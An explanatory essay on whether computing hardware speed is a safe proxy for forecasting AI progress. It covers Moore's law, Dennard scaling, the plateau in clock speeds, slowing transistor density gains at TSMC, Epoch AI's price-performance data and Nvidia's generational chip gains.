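# Is the speed of computing hardware a safe proxy for AI progress when hardware improves in starts and stops?

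## What it means to use hardware speed as a proxy for AI progress

Using hardware speed as a proxy for AI progress means using the trend in computer chip speed to predict when advances in artificial intelligence (AI) will come. A proxy is an easily measured quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure. Researchers have no agreed unit for how capable an AI system is, but chip makers publish the speed of each new product, and the record of improvement goes back about sixty years. The best-known summary of that record is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors (tiny switches that carry out computations) on a chip doubles about every two years.

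In its plain form the inference goes like this:

1. Chips improve at a known rate, and will keep doing so.
2. An AI system with a given capability needs a certain amount of computing power.
3. Therefore the capability will arrive at about the time the hardware trend reaches that amount.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician Vinge (1993) used hardware progress to predict when AI would surpass humans. Computer hardware had followed "an amazingly steady curve" for decades, and "based largely on this trend" Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said it would be surprising if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. But Vinge thought that developing the software would probably involve many false starts, so the machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. Vinge also allowed that the hardware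 curve might level off in the early 2000s if engineers could not automate increasingly complex chip design.

Forecasters now include more than hardware speed in their estimates. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply three yearly growth factors in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study: 1.5 for the computing power a dollar buys, 2.5 for investment in hardware and 3 for the efficiency of algorithms. They round the product, 11.25, down to ten. They consider the growth of computing power tractable to forecast, but think it is hard to predict how that growth will translate into capability.

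Either version works best if hardware improves smoothly, and lately it has not. The research group Epoch AI found that AI chip performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year from the start of 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as a new generation of Nvidia chips took over the market. How much this unevenness matters depends on what "hardware speed" refers to, because people use the phrase for at least five quantities.

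### Five measures of hardware speed

Clock speed is the number of cycles a processor goes through each second. Transistor density is the number of transistors on a given area of chip, and is the measure closest to the original Moore's law. Density can rise without clock speed rising because designers may use the extra transistors for memory or for more processing units working in parallel, which doesn't make any single unit faster. This happened in the mid-2000s, when clock speeds stopped climbing but transistor counts kept rising.

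A chip's FLOP/s is the number of arithmetic operations on numbers with a fractional part (FLOPs) that it can do per second. FLOP/s can grow faster than transistor density because a specialized chip does more of the needed arithmetic with the same number of transistors. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of essays on forecasting, gives the example of AI researchers moving from general-purpose processors to graphics chips, whose many small units calculate in parallel. For this reason, the series says that Moore's law provides "minimal information value" as a guide to AI hardware.

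Price-performance is the computing speed that one inflation-adjusted dollar of hardware buys. When chip prices change, it grows at a different rate from chip speed. Nvidia's GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of its 2016 P100, but Epoch AI puts its price at about 5.5 times as high, so a dollar buys only about 37 times as much performance.

Total installed computing power is the combined power of all the chips in service, so it can grow without any improvement in chips if buyers order more of them. In 2023, while price-performance was nearly flat, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing roughly sixfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Sales only approximate installed computing power, since new chips may wait for a data center and old ones wear out. Claims that Moore's law has ended and that AI computing is booming may therefore both be right,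 because they refer to different measures.

### From chips to capability in two formulas

Developers create a modern AI model by training it, which means adjusting it through an enormous number of calculations over data. Training compute is the total number of those operations, and four things determine it:

Training compute = price-performance × hardware spending × share of peak speed achieved × training time

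Multiplying price-performance, in FLOP/s per dollar, by the dollars spent on chips for a training run gives the cluster's peak speed. Real runs fall short of the peak because chips wait for memory and for one another. Large runs typically achieve 30–50% of it, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its methods. Multiplying the achieved speed by the length of the run in seconds gives the number of operations. The guide's example is ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, which took about 2,500 chip-days to train on chips with a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s each. At an assumed 30% of peak, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ operations. Price doesn't appear in this calculation because dollars spent divided by dollars per chip is the number of chips.

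Because the terms multiply, their growth factors multiply too. If price-performance doubles and hardware spending triples in one year while the other two terms stay constant, training compute grows sixfold. Taking base-10 logarithms turns this product into a sum, 0.30 + 0.48 = 0.78, so better chips account for 0.30 of the 0.78, or 39% of the growth. If price-performance instead stays flat for a year while spending still triples, compute grows threefold, so the pause slows growth without stopping it. A thousandfold increase would take 3.9 years at the faster rate and 6.3 years at the slower one. Buyers would have to raise spending sixfold that year to offset the pause completely.

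Epoch AI has estimated what drove the growth in compute used for leading AI training runs since 2018. Its median estimates attribute only about a quarter of that growth to faster chips, and the rest to more chips and longer runs.

A second formula connects training compute to what the model can do:

Capability = F(algorithmic gain × training compute)

Algorithmic gain is the factor by which better methods and data have cut the compute needed for a given result since some reference date. Its product with training compute is called effective compute. F is whatever function turns effective compute into capability. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use this formula with a concrete measure of capability, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. Taking logarithms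 and differentiating, they get:

growth rate of capability = returns to compute × (growth rate of training compute + growth rate of algorithmic gain)

"Returns to compute" here means the percentage by which capability rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same.

If algorithms also improve threefold during the year in the toy case, effective compute rises 18-fold, or ninefold if chips stand still. The pause then removes 24% of the logarithmic growth, compared with 39% without the algorithmic gains. By the same calculation, better hardware accounts for about a sixth of the total growth from the three factors given by Genewein and colleagues, which is a small share for a quantity meant to serve as a proxy for the rest.

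Two parts of the second formula are uncertain. The first is the shape of F. If each equal step in capability takes ten times more effective compute, exponential growth in compute produces only linear progress. If capability rises in proportion to effective compute, progress is exponential too. Whitfill and colleagues argue for a power law, in which doubling effective compute always multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. They tested this on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in training compute but share the same algorithms. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation in log time horizon within each combination of model family and benchmark. But they inferred most of those horizons from other benchmarks, the line flattened somewhat at the upper end, and they do not call the result decisive.

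The other weakness is the assumption that the contributions of compute and algorithms can simply be multiplied together. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that this works only if algorithmic progress is scale-free, meaning that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a huge one. Often it does not. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gains to two changes that both help more at larger scale. One is the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and the other is a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If so, some of the gains that forecasters credit to better algorithms would not have appeared without more compute, and a hardware pause could reduce the contributions of both compute and algorithms.

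### Computing power against ideas

An older disagreement about what AI progress consists of underlies the formulas. People who trust the hardware trend can point to the long record set out in *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Sutton (2019), one of the founders of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). Sutton argues that researchers work as if the computing power available to them were fixed, so they try to improve a program by building in what people know about the problem. This helps at first. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, computation becomes vastly cheaper. The built-in knowledge stops producing gains, and it complicates the program in ways that make extra computation harder to use. A simpler method that can use the extra computation then overtakes it. Sutton names two such methods, search and learning.

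Sutton's examples are good ones. The machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Some twenty years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition sponsored by the US defense research agency DARPA in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that used detailed knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Sutton attributes this pattern ultimately to Moore's law, or more exactly to the exponentially falling cost of computation.

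The opposite intuition is that fast hardware achieves nothing without the right program. McCarthy (2007), another of the field's founders, held in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* that the computers of thirty years earlier were already "fast enough if only we knew how to program them". He thought that if a program needs a great deal of computation to match a person, its designers do not understand the task. On this view, AI still lacks fundamental ideas, and chip speeds cannot be used to predict when those ideas will arrive. The investor Paul Allen made a similar case against forecasts of superhuman AI by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes his argument that the software would have to come from a detailed understanding of the brain, a way of copying brains or building an equivalent from scratch, and that hardware by itself provides none of these.

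Chess also gives McCarthy's side some support. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2013 essay *When Will AI Be Created?*, Deep Blue ran about 1.5 trillion instructions per second in 1997, and six years later a program called Deep Junior played at the same level with a hundredth of that speed.

Both views help explain progress in Go. McCarthy wrote in 2007 that Go programs were very bad despite considerable effort, and blamed a missing intellectual mechanism. The programs that eventually won did use new ideas, but these were, as Sutton would insist, ideas for using a great deal of computation. Sutton's own account allows for both explanations, since it says hand-built knowledge lost out only after computing power had become plentiful and researchers had found a way to use it well. His argument is strong evidence about which methods win in the long run, but rather weak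 evidence about when, because the essay doesn't say how long it takes to find a way to use the computing power. Chess and Go programmers had the same hardware trend behind them, yet their successes came two decades apart.

### What a safe proxy has to do

Hardware speed need not cause AI progress single-handedly to be useful for dating it. A proxy is safe for that purpose if it passes three tests:

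1. It moves with AI capability over the period of the forecast.
2. The relation survives a hardware pause (a period in which performance hardly improves) or a hardware step (a large gain within a short time).
3. Forecasters can predict the proxy itself.

MIRI asked for something similar, a measure that is predictable enough to extrapolate and that, at some level, robustly implies human-level AI, meaning AI able to do essentially all the intellectual work people do. Playing strength in computer chess met the first requirement but not the second. When the chess master David Levy asked participants in the 1989 computer chess championship when a program would beat the human champion, only one of 43 named the right year, and most guessed too late. Simple extrapolation of the trend in playing strength got it almost exactly right. But grandmaster-level programs did not bring machine "ultra-intelligence"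 very close, although the mathematician I. J. Good had written in 1976 that they would.

The best evidence that hardware speed and AI progress move together concerns training compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that the share of performance explained by scaling up compute rose from 77% to 88% among the most capable models, as their training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold. That result doesn't automatically apply to chip speed, which is only one of several factors that determine training compute. Also, any two quantities that grow steadily will track each other closely, whether or not one drives the other, so years of smooth growth reveal little about what would happen if chips stalled. The proxy therefore needs a separate test during pauses and jumps in hardware speed, when the effect of chips can be distinguished from other causes of AI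 progress.

Hardware has a more predictable record than software. MIRI knew of no software trend, with the possible exception of chess, that had been as robust over several decades as Moore's law. Still, the hardware trend may not continue. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, argued that models of AI progress should treat hardware as a separate variable with its own uncertainty. Ajeya Cotra took this approach in an influential 2020 model of AI timelines, which assumed that price-performance would double every 2.5 years and level off after a millionfold gain by 2100. *Transformative AI and Compute* reports that Cotra considered this hardware forecast probably the least informed piece of the model.

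## What smaller transistors delivered, and where the gains slow

For about forty years engineers improved nearly every measure of hardware speed by making transistors smaller. Smaller transistors cost less, switched faster and used less energy, and more of them fitted on a chip. A forecaster could use almost any of these measures as a proxy and get much the same answer. In the mid-2000s the measures diverged, and the answer began to depend on which one the forecaster chose.

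### Moore's two forecasts

Moore's law started as a claim about cost. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, asked how many components a manufacturer should put on a chip to make each one as cheap as possible. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them. But a more complex circuit is more likely to contain a defect, and past some point the discarded chips push the cost per component back up. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. That number had been doubling every year, and Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 in 1970, at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component, and 65,000 in 1975. He drew the line through only five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a page on the law's origin.

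The forecast held up well. Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke down the 65,000-fold growth since 1959 by cause. Larger chips had contributed a factor of about 20 and finer lines a factor of about 32, or about 640 together. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that used less of the chip's area for wiring and gaps between components.

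Cleverness had supplied about 42% of the growth on a logarithmic scale, more than either of the other causes, but it was nearly used up. The newest memory devices already packed their components about as tightly as was geometrically possible, and Moore thought further cleverness could increase the component count by at most a factor of four. Chip area and line width could keep improving as before. On their own they had doubled the component count about every 1.7 years, and Moore predicted a doubling every two years by the end of the decade, the version of Moore's law that people now quote.

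In 1975 the total still followed a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and only its components showed that growth was about to slow. Anyone who had simply extended the line would have expected growth twice as fast on that scale.

### Dennard scaling, step by step

The number of components doesn't determine how fast they work. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) linked size to speed in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, where they worked out how to shrink a transistor and keep it working properly. In the type they studied, an electrode called the gate sits on a thin insulating layer above the silicon. When the gate's voltage passes a threshold, current flows through a channel underneath.

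Their recipe uses one number, κ (kappa). Divide every length by κ, including the thickness of the insulator. Divide every voltage by κ. Multiply by κ the concentration of the impurities that make the silicon conduct. The rest follows:

1. The electric field is voltage divided by distance, so it stays the same, and electrons move as fast as before.
2. The current through the transistor falls by a factor of κ.
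3. Capacitance, the charge a circuit must store for each volt, is proportional to area divided by insulator thickness. Area falls by κ² and thickness by κ, so capacitance falls by κ.
4. Switching time is proportional to voltage × capacitance ÷ current, or (1/κ)(1/κ) ÷ (1/κ) = 1/κ. The circuit is κ times as fast.
5. Power is voltage × current, so each circuit uses 1/κ² as much.
6. Each circuit also occupies 1/κ² of the area, so power per unit of area does not change.

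A typical new generation of chips had a κ of about 1.4. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area and each switched 1.4 times as fast, so the chip did 2.8 times as much switching per second for the same power and got no hotter. Dennard and colleagues tested the rules by building transistors at two sizes, with κ equal to 5. Once they rescaled voltage and current by five, the two sets of measurements were quite similar.

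As long as shrinking transistors raised transistor density, clock speed and energy efficiency together, it made little difference that forecasters were vague about which one they meant.

### Why clock speeds stopped rising

The 1974 paper also identified the flaw that later ended this pattern. A transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current, and the leakage grows exponentially as the threshold voltage falls. The rate of this growth depends on temperature, not on the transistor's size, so shrinking the transistor doesn't help.

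*A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006) reports that, at high operating temperature, lowering the threshold voltage by about 100 millivolts increases leakage tenfold, so lowering it by 200 millivolts increases leakage about a hundredfold. Early transistors leaked so little that designers could ignore it. By the 90-nanometer generation of the mid-2000s, with supply voltages of 1 to 1.2 volts, leakage could be a significant part of a chip's total power, and lowering the threshold further would have increased that total.

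A fixed threshold voltage also keeps the supply voltage from falling much, because transistors slow down sharply when the two get close. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues report in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that supply voltage had fallen slowly, if at all, since the 130-nanometer generation. Separately, the insulator leaks significant current when it is thinner than about seven atoms, according to The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026). Manufacturers solved that problem in 2007 with new materials such as hafnium oxide, but no new insulator changes how leakage in switched-off transistors depends on the threshold voltage.

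If lengths shrink by a factor of κ while voltage stays the same, circuits can still become κ times as fast and κ² times as dense, but each one uses as much power as before. Power per unit of area therefore rises by a factor of κ². Over two generations, that means each square millimeter gives off four times as much heat.

Leakage does not quite explain the whole slowdown, because clock speeds had been rising faster than transistors were improving. Kahng (2002), in *ITRS-2001 Overview*, splits the usual doubling of clock speed per generation into two factors of 1.4. One came from faster transistors, and the other from dividing each task into shorter stages, so that a signal passed through fewer transistors per clock cycle. Designers were running out of stages to divide. Such techniques had also used up much of the margin for extra heat. Horowitz and colleagues found that power per unit of area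 had already risen 30-fold since the mid-1980s, even though voltages were falling for much of that time.

The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) found that the speed of a single program on standard benchmarks grew by more than 50% a year until about 2004, a hundredfold gain per decade, and much more slowly afterward. Clock frequency and chip power also leveled off.

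People who extrapolated clock speed got it wrong in both directions. In 1989 Intel projected from twenty years of data that processors would run at over 250 MHz in 2000, but they passed 1,000 MHz that year. Kahng's overview of the 2001 International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, the industry's shared planning document, shows a projected clock speed of 28,751 MHz for 2016, about six times what processors reached. The data list for the futurist Ray Kurzweil's chart *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic* gives the roadmap's 2002 update as the source for every point from 2001 to 2016, so most of those points were projections.

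The 2001 roadmap material already warned that clock speeds could not keep doubling with each generation. Kahng's *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap* describes how the expected growth in clock speed was cut from 17% a year to 8% in 2007, and later to 4%. Even 8% was more than the roadmap's contributors could see in actual products, but they kept it because they feared that projecting no growth would stall innovations that other kinds of chip needed. A roadmap like this is partly a target, which makes it a poor source of forecasts.

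### Many slower processors

Once clock speeds stopped rising, designers used the extra transistors to put more processors (cores) on each chip. This saves power because a slower circuit can run at a lower voltage. Two units at half speed do the same work as one at full speed but use less energy, as Horowitz and colleagues explain. Dennard, Cai and Kumar estimated that going from the 65- to the 32-nanometer generation, with a modest cut in voltage, would let a chip with the same total power hold four times as many processors, each about 32% faster, which works out to about 5.3 times the throughput.

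Parallel hardware speeds up only work that can be divided into parts that run at the same time. Many ordinary programs don't divide well, but neural networks do, because most of their work is multiplying large grids of numbers, and each entry in the result can be calculated separately.

The one kind of hardware improvement that continued was the kind AI could use. Clock speeds plateaued between 2004 and 2007. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom, appeared in 2012 and trained on two graphics chips. AlphaGo beat a Go champion in 2016, and ChatGPT came out in 2022. A forecaster in 2007 who took "hardware speed" to mean clock speed, and correctly saw that it had stalled, would have predicted slow progress in AI just before its fastest advance. Clock speed therefore fails the first test of a safe proxy, which is that it moves with AI capability. Total throughput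 per chip does much better on this test over the same years, so not every measure of hardware speed fails it.

### How much each remaining measure has slowed

**Energy efficiency** has the longest record. Jonathan Koomey found in 2010 that computations per unit of energy had doubled about every 1.57 years for half a century, starting well before silicon chips. Koomey and Samuel Naffziger re-examined the data in 2016 and found that after 2000 the doubling time had lengthened to about 2.6 years. Over a decade, efficiency improves 83-fold at the first rate and 14-fold at the second.

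This may be the slowdown that matters most for large AI data centers, because they need enormous amounts of electricity. The National Research Council had already concluded in 2011 that power was the limiting factor for single processors.

**Logic density** is the number of transistors per unit of area in the circuits that calculate. The best current evidence comes from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's AI chips. The table uses TSMC's figures for N2, a process that entered production in late 2025, and its 2025 announcement of A14, the next full generation. AnandTech's *TSMC Unveils N2 Process Node* provides the figures for the generation before N2.

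| New process and its predecessor | Volume production | Speed gain at the same power | Or power saving at the same speed | Density gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N3E over N5 | 2023 | 18% | 34% | about 1.3×, mixed chip |
| N2 over the 3-nanometer process | 2025 | 15% | 30% | over 1.15×, mixed chip |
| A14 over N2 | 2028 (planned) | up to 15% | up to 30% | over 1.2×, logic only |

"Mixed chip" means TSMC's standard blend of 50% logic, 30% on-chip memory and 20% analog circuits, so the last row is not strictly comparable with the others. Even so, N2's gains are much smaller than those under Dennard's recipe, which gave each generation twice the density and 1.4 times the speed, with each transistor using half the power. N2 offers 15% more density, and the customer must choose between the extra speed and the power saving.

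If each generation takes two to three years and raises density by 15 to 20%, density would take roughly 8 to 15 years to double. A 30% power saving per generation is a 1.43-fold gain in efficiency, so efficiency would roughly double in two generations, or about five years. Chip designers must get any further gains from something other than smaller transistors.

The gains between full generations are even smaller. TSMC (2026) announced N2U, a refinement of N2 with 3–4% more speed or 8–10% less power, and 2–3% more logic density. Another planned process, A13, shrinks a chip's area by 6%, according to SemiWiki. These refinements are useful to a company that wants a cheap upgrade, but they improve chips far less than a full generation does.

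Gains have slowed the most in **on-chip memory**. Processors keep the data they are working on in small, fast memory cells called SRAM. James reports in *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details* that these cells are no smaller in N3E than in N5, the previous generation.

N2 improved memory density by about 10%, to 38 million bits per square millimeter, but reports differ on how. Before TSMC presented the process, Tom's Hardware reported in *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* that the cell area had shrunk from 0.021 to 0.0175 square micrometers. After a later, more detailed presentation, LaPedus reported in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* that the area was unchanged at 0.021, and that TSMC made room by shrinking the supporting circuits around the cells. If he is right, the gain came from what Moore called cleverness, and there is a limit to how far the supporting circuits can shrink.

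When memory stops shrinking, the whole chip shrinks less. Suppose half of a chip's area is logic and half is memory. If logic density doubles while memory density stays the same, the same design needs 75% of its old area, instead of the 50% it would need if both doubled. This particularly affects AI chips because they often sit idle waiting for data.

**Cost per transistor** was the subject of Moore's original law. It is the hardest of the four to measure because manufacturers rarely publish what they charge for a finished silicon wafer, but the pressure on it is clearly upward. James reports that the 3-nanometer generation raised manufacturing costs because some layers needed several passes of extreme ultraviolet light, the technique that prints the finest patterns. For N3E, TSMC returned to a single pass on some layers and accepted a lower transistor density.

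When transistor density doubled, a wafer could cost twice as much without making each transistor more expensive. When density rises by only 15%, a wafer that costs 16% more makes each transistor slightly more expensive. So although density and price-performance once rose together, density could now rise while price-performance falls.

### Epoch AI's model of the physical limits

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* is the most explicit attempt to estimate when the slowing gains will stop for graphics chips (GPUs), which train most AI models. It uses data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021.

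The researchers began with 21 features of each chip and looked for the smallest set that explained its speed. Two were enough: transistor size and the number of cores. The number of cores alone accounts for about 94% of the variation in the logarithm of speed, and transistor size alone for about 51%. The two overlap, because smaller transistors are what make room for more cores. From there the model works as follows:

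1. Extend the historical trends in transistor size and core count for the best GPUs.
2. Stop the shrinkage at a physical limit, drawn at random from a range that lies mostly between 0.7 and 3 nanometers.
3. After that, let the number of cores keep growing by giving each core fewer transistors, until a second limit. The leanest GPU in the data had about 600,000 transistors per core, and the leanest one used for machine learning had about 2.4 million.
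4. Convert the resulting size and core count into speed, and repeat 1,000 times with different draws.

Each simulated path bends twice and then goes flat. The median date is 2030 for when transistors stop shrinking and 2033 for the limit on cores. The model predicts a plateau starting between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic.

The model has to plateau because it has only two sources of improvement and both are capped. The exercise estimates when one particular route to improvement runs out, and Epoch AI is open about most of what it leaves out. The model doesn't count gains from stacking circuits in three dimensions. It also doesn't include heat explicitly, although some of the size limits it draws on take heat into account. Finally, it excludes tensor cores, the parts of a modern GPU built specifically for AI arithmetic.

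The last omission matters most when one compares the forecast with the chips of 2026. By Nvidia's specifications, a GPU in its GB300 systems performs about 80 trillion (8 × 10¹³) ordinary 32-bit FLOP/s. This is close to the bottom of the predicted plateau, so the model looks reasonable on its own terms. In the 16-bit format that AI developers commonly use, however, the same GPU performs more than 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. AI computing had therefore passed the top of the predicted range before the plateau was due to begin, so the forecast was not a ceiling on it.

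Another problem is that the model measures transistor size by the manufacturer's label for each process, such as "5 nanometer". Epoch AI found that these labels had tracked the transistor's smallest dimension in the past, but lately they have not matched changes in density. If the labels were literal, going from 3 to 2 nanometers would multiply density by 2.25, whereas TSMC reports a gain of a little over 1.15 times for the mixed chip. The 2-nanometer label is already within the range that the model treats as the limit of shrinking, yet TSMC is planning further generations.

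Transistor improvements are therefore more likely to slow gradually than to stop suddenly. The model assumes that transistors shrink at their old pace until about 2030 and then stop shrinking. Judging by TSMC's figures, the pace has already dropped, and small gains should continue for some time after 2030. A forecast based on the model would be too optimistic about the next few years and too pessimistic about the years after 2030.

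### Candidates for a new hardware step

Kurzweil and others expect a new technology to take over whenever an old one reaches its limits. Several candidates exist, at very different stages of development.

**New transistor structures** are the most advanced and are already in mass production. N2 uses transistors whose gate wraps all the way around thin sheets of silicon, which gives better control over leakage. As the table shows, they bring one more ordinary generation of improvement. Toshiba researchers demonstrated a transistor with a wraparound gate in 1988, 37 years before TSMC began volume production of its own, so a laboratory demonstration is of little use in predicting when a hardware step will come.

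Two further changes are in development. One moves the power supply wiring to the back of the chip, which frees space on the front for signals. TSMC plans this for its A16 process, which has slipped to 2027, and for A12 in 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029*. The other, called a CFET, stacks the two complementary types of transistor on top of each other instead of side by side. TSMC (2024) lists a first demonstration of a CFET inverter built as a single piece. An inverter has two transistors and is about the simplest logic circuit, so any gain for a full processor is still a projection.

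**Three-dimensional stacking** has the most room to grow. Manufacturers already stack memory. Samsung has sold flash chips with stacked layers of cells since 2013, and AI processors sit beside stacks of memory chips. Stacking many layers of logic is harder. Epoch AI cites a 2021 analysis by the writer Veedrac, who argued that density could still improve 20- to 100-fold, depending on whether engineers can stack layers with little overhead for wiring and power. A hundredfold gain would be a clear hardware step, but nobody has built such a chip.

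Heat is the main obstacle to stacking transistors in layers. In his 1965 article, Moore expected chips to stay cool because they are flat, which puts every source of heat close to a surface. In a stack, some layers are farther from the surface, and two equally busy layers send twice as much heat through it as one. Shrinking the transistors doesn't compensate, because voltages no longer fall with size. Memory is easier to stack because most of its cells are idle at any moment.

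Cooling the chip far below room temperature would reduce leakage, because temperature sets how steeply leakage depends on the threshold voltage. Dennard, Cai and Kumar discussed this in 2006 as a possible direction. The physics is sound, but refrigeration takes energy, and AI data centers do not cool their chips this way.

**Optical and analog computing** would replace part of the digital arithmetic. In an analog chip, the strength of each connection in a neural network is stored as an electrical conductance, and the currents through many connections add up to the answer. An optical chip does something similar with light. IBM has run speech recognition on an analog chip, and the company Lightmatter has run standard image and language models on an optical processor.

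The claim that either method can train a leading AI model more cheaply than digital chips is still a projection. Analog signals carry noise, which limits precision, and converting them to digital form and back takes energy and chip area. Both methods also speed up mainly the multiplications. If multiplication takes 80% of a job's time, even an infinitely fast multiplier makes the whole job only five times faster, because the other 20% still depends on the conventional electronics that store and move the data.

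## Why AI chips improve unevenly from one generation to the next

Transistor density now grows by only 15 to 20% per generation, yet AI chips have been improving much faster. Epoch AI estimates that from 2023 to 2025, the average performance per dollar spent on AI chips rose about 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Most of the gain came in one burst after mid-2024, as buyers moved to Nvidia's new Blackwell generation.

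### How a new chip moves the average

For each quarter, Epoch AI adds up the performance of all the AI chips sold and divides it by what they cost:

price-performance = sum of (performance × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

The performance per dollar that buyers get is an average across old and new chips, weighted by spending. Suppose an old chip delivers 1 unit of performance per dollar and a new one delivers 2. When buyers spend a quarter of their money on the new chip, the average is 1.25, and when they spend half, it is 1.5. The average keeps rising until buyers spend all their money on the new chip, then stays flat until another one arrives.

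The table shows the formula's results for Epoch AI's quarterly data. A value of 1 equals the performance per dollar of an H100, Nvidia's previous main chip, at its 2025 price.

| Quarter | Blackwell's share of spending | Average performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 0% | 0.92 |
| 2024 Q2 | 0% | 0.98 |
| 2024 Q4 | 20% | 1.29 |
| 2025 Q1 | 47% | 1.60 |
| 2025 Q2 | 60% | 1.96 |
| 2025 Q3 | 72% | 2.27 |
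| 2025 Q4 | 79% | 2.32 |

The average more than doubled because buyers moved their spending from the H100 to the GB200, the first widely sold Blackwell chip. The individual chips changed little. The H100 went from 0.80 to 1.00 over the three years because it got cheaper, and the GB200 stayed at about 1.75. In the last quarter of 2025, the average rose by less than 3%. One quarter is weak evidence, but a new flat stretch would make sense once most buyers have switched.

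The series is an imperfect measure of hardware progress. Epoch AI takes each chip's peak speed from its specification sheet, but real workloads run slower, by amounts that differ between chips. Most chips are listed at a single price, so the series leaves out later discounts and markups. The prices are for buying a chip without its server, and companies that rent computing power pay different prices.

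The prices also aren't fully comparable, because Nvidia's include its profit, while Epoch AI values Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners. This is one reason Google's TPU v6e scores 5.88 at the end of 2025 and Nvidia's GB300 only 2.33. If spending shifted from Nvidia to Google, the average would jump even if no chip improved.

### What makes a hardware step

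In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Dally (2023), Nvidia's chief scientist, explains where the jumps come from. He found that the peak speed of the company's chips at running trained AI models rose about a thousandfold in a decade. Merritt traces this trend in *Heeding Huang's Law*, which uses the name the trend took from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

| Chip | Year | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Gain over the previous chip | Main changes |
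|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X | 2012 | 3.9 | | 32-bit numbers |
| M40 | 2015 | 6.8 | 1.7× | Same manufacturing process, new design |
| P100 | 2016 | 21 | 3.1× | 16-bit numbers, new process |
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 5.9× | Matrix circuits |
| Q8000 | 2018 | 261 | 2.1× | 8-bit matrix circuits |
| A100 | 2020 | 1,248 | 4.8× | Skipping zeros, new process |
| H100 | 2022 | 4,000 | 3.2× | 8-bit floating-point numbers, new process |

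The gains range from 1.7-fold to 5.9-fold because each generation combined a different set of changes. The largest jump, from the P100 to the V100, owed little to smaller transistors, since Dally puts both chips in the same 16-nanometer class. He splits the whole thousandfold gain into four factors:

- about 16 from shorter number formats
- about 12.5 from more complex instructions
- about 2.5 from better manufacturing processes
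- about 2 from skipping zeros

On a logarithmic scale, manufacturing accounts for only 13% of the total.

A number format sets how many bits (zeros and ones) a chip uses for each number. To multiply two numbers, the circuit combines every bit of one with every bit of the other, so 32-bit numbers need 1,024 combinations and 16-bit numbers need 256. Halving the length therefore cuts the energy per multiplication to about a quarter, and going from 32 bits to 8 gives Dally's factor of 16. Graphics needs the longer numbers, but neural networks don't need most of that precision. The Next Platform attributes a factor of only 4 to shorter numbers, equal to the reduction in bits, and so attributes more of the gain to chip design. It gives the same figure as Dally for manufacturing.

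Complex instructions save energy in a different way. Before a chip can calculate anything, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers. By Dally's estimate, this preparation takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while one multiplication and addition takes 1.5, so an instruction that does only that spends most of its energy on preparation. The V100 introduced tensor cores, circuits that follow a single instruction to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of numbers and add the result to a third, a total of 128 operations. The arithmetic for this instruction takes 110 picojoules, while the preparation still takes about 30.

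To use the zero-skipping feature, developers set two of every four weights (the numbers a network learns in training) to zero and retrain the rest. The chip then does half as many multiplications. Networks not prepared this way get no benefit.

In a talk for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally extended the tally to Blackwell and put the total at 5,000-fold in 12 years. That makes Blackwell's peak five times the H100's. Going from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers doubled the peak, and joining two dies (pieces of silicon), each as large as the printing equipment allows, and selling them as one GPU doubled it again. Everything else contributed a factor of about 1.25. Dally admits that counting two dies as one GPU is a bit of a cheat. It makes each GPU faster, but Nvidia has to pay for twice as much silicon.

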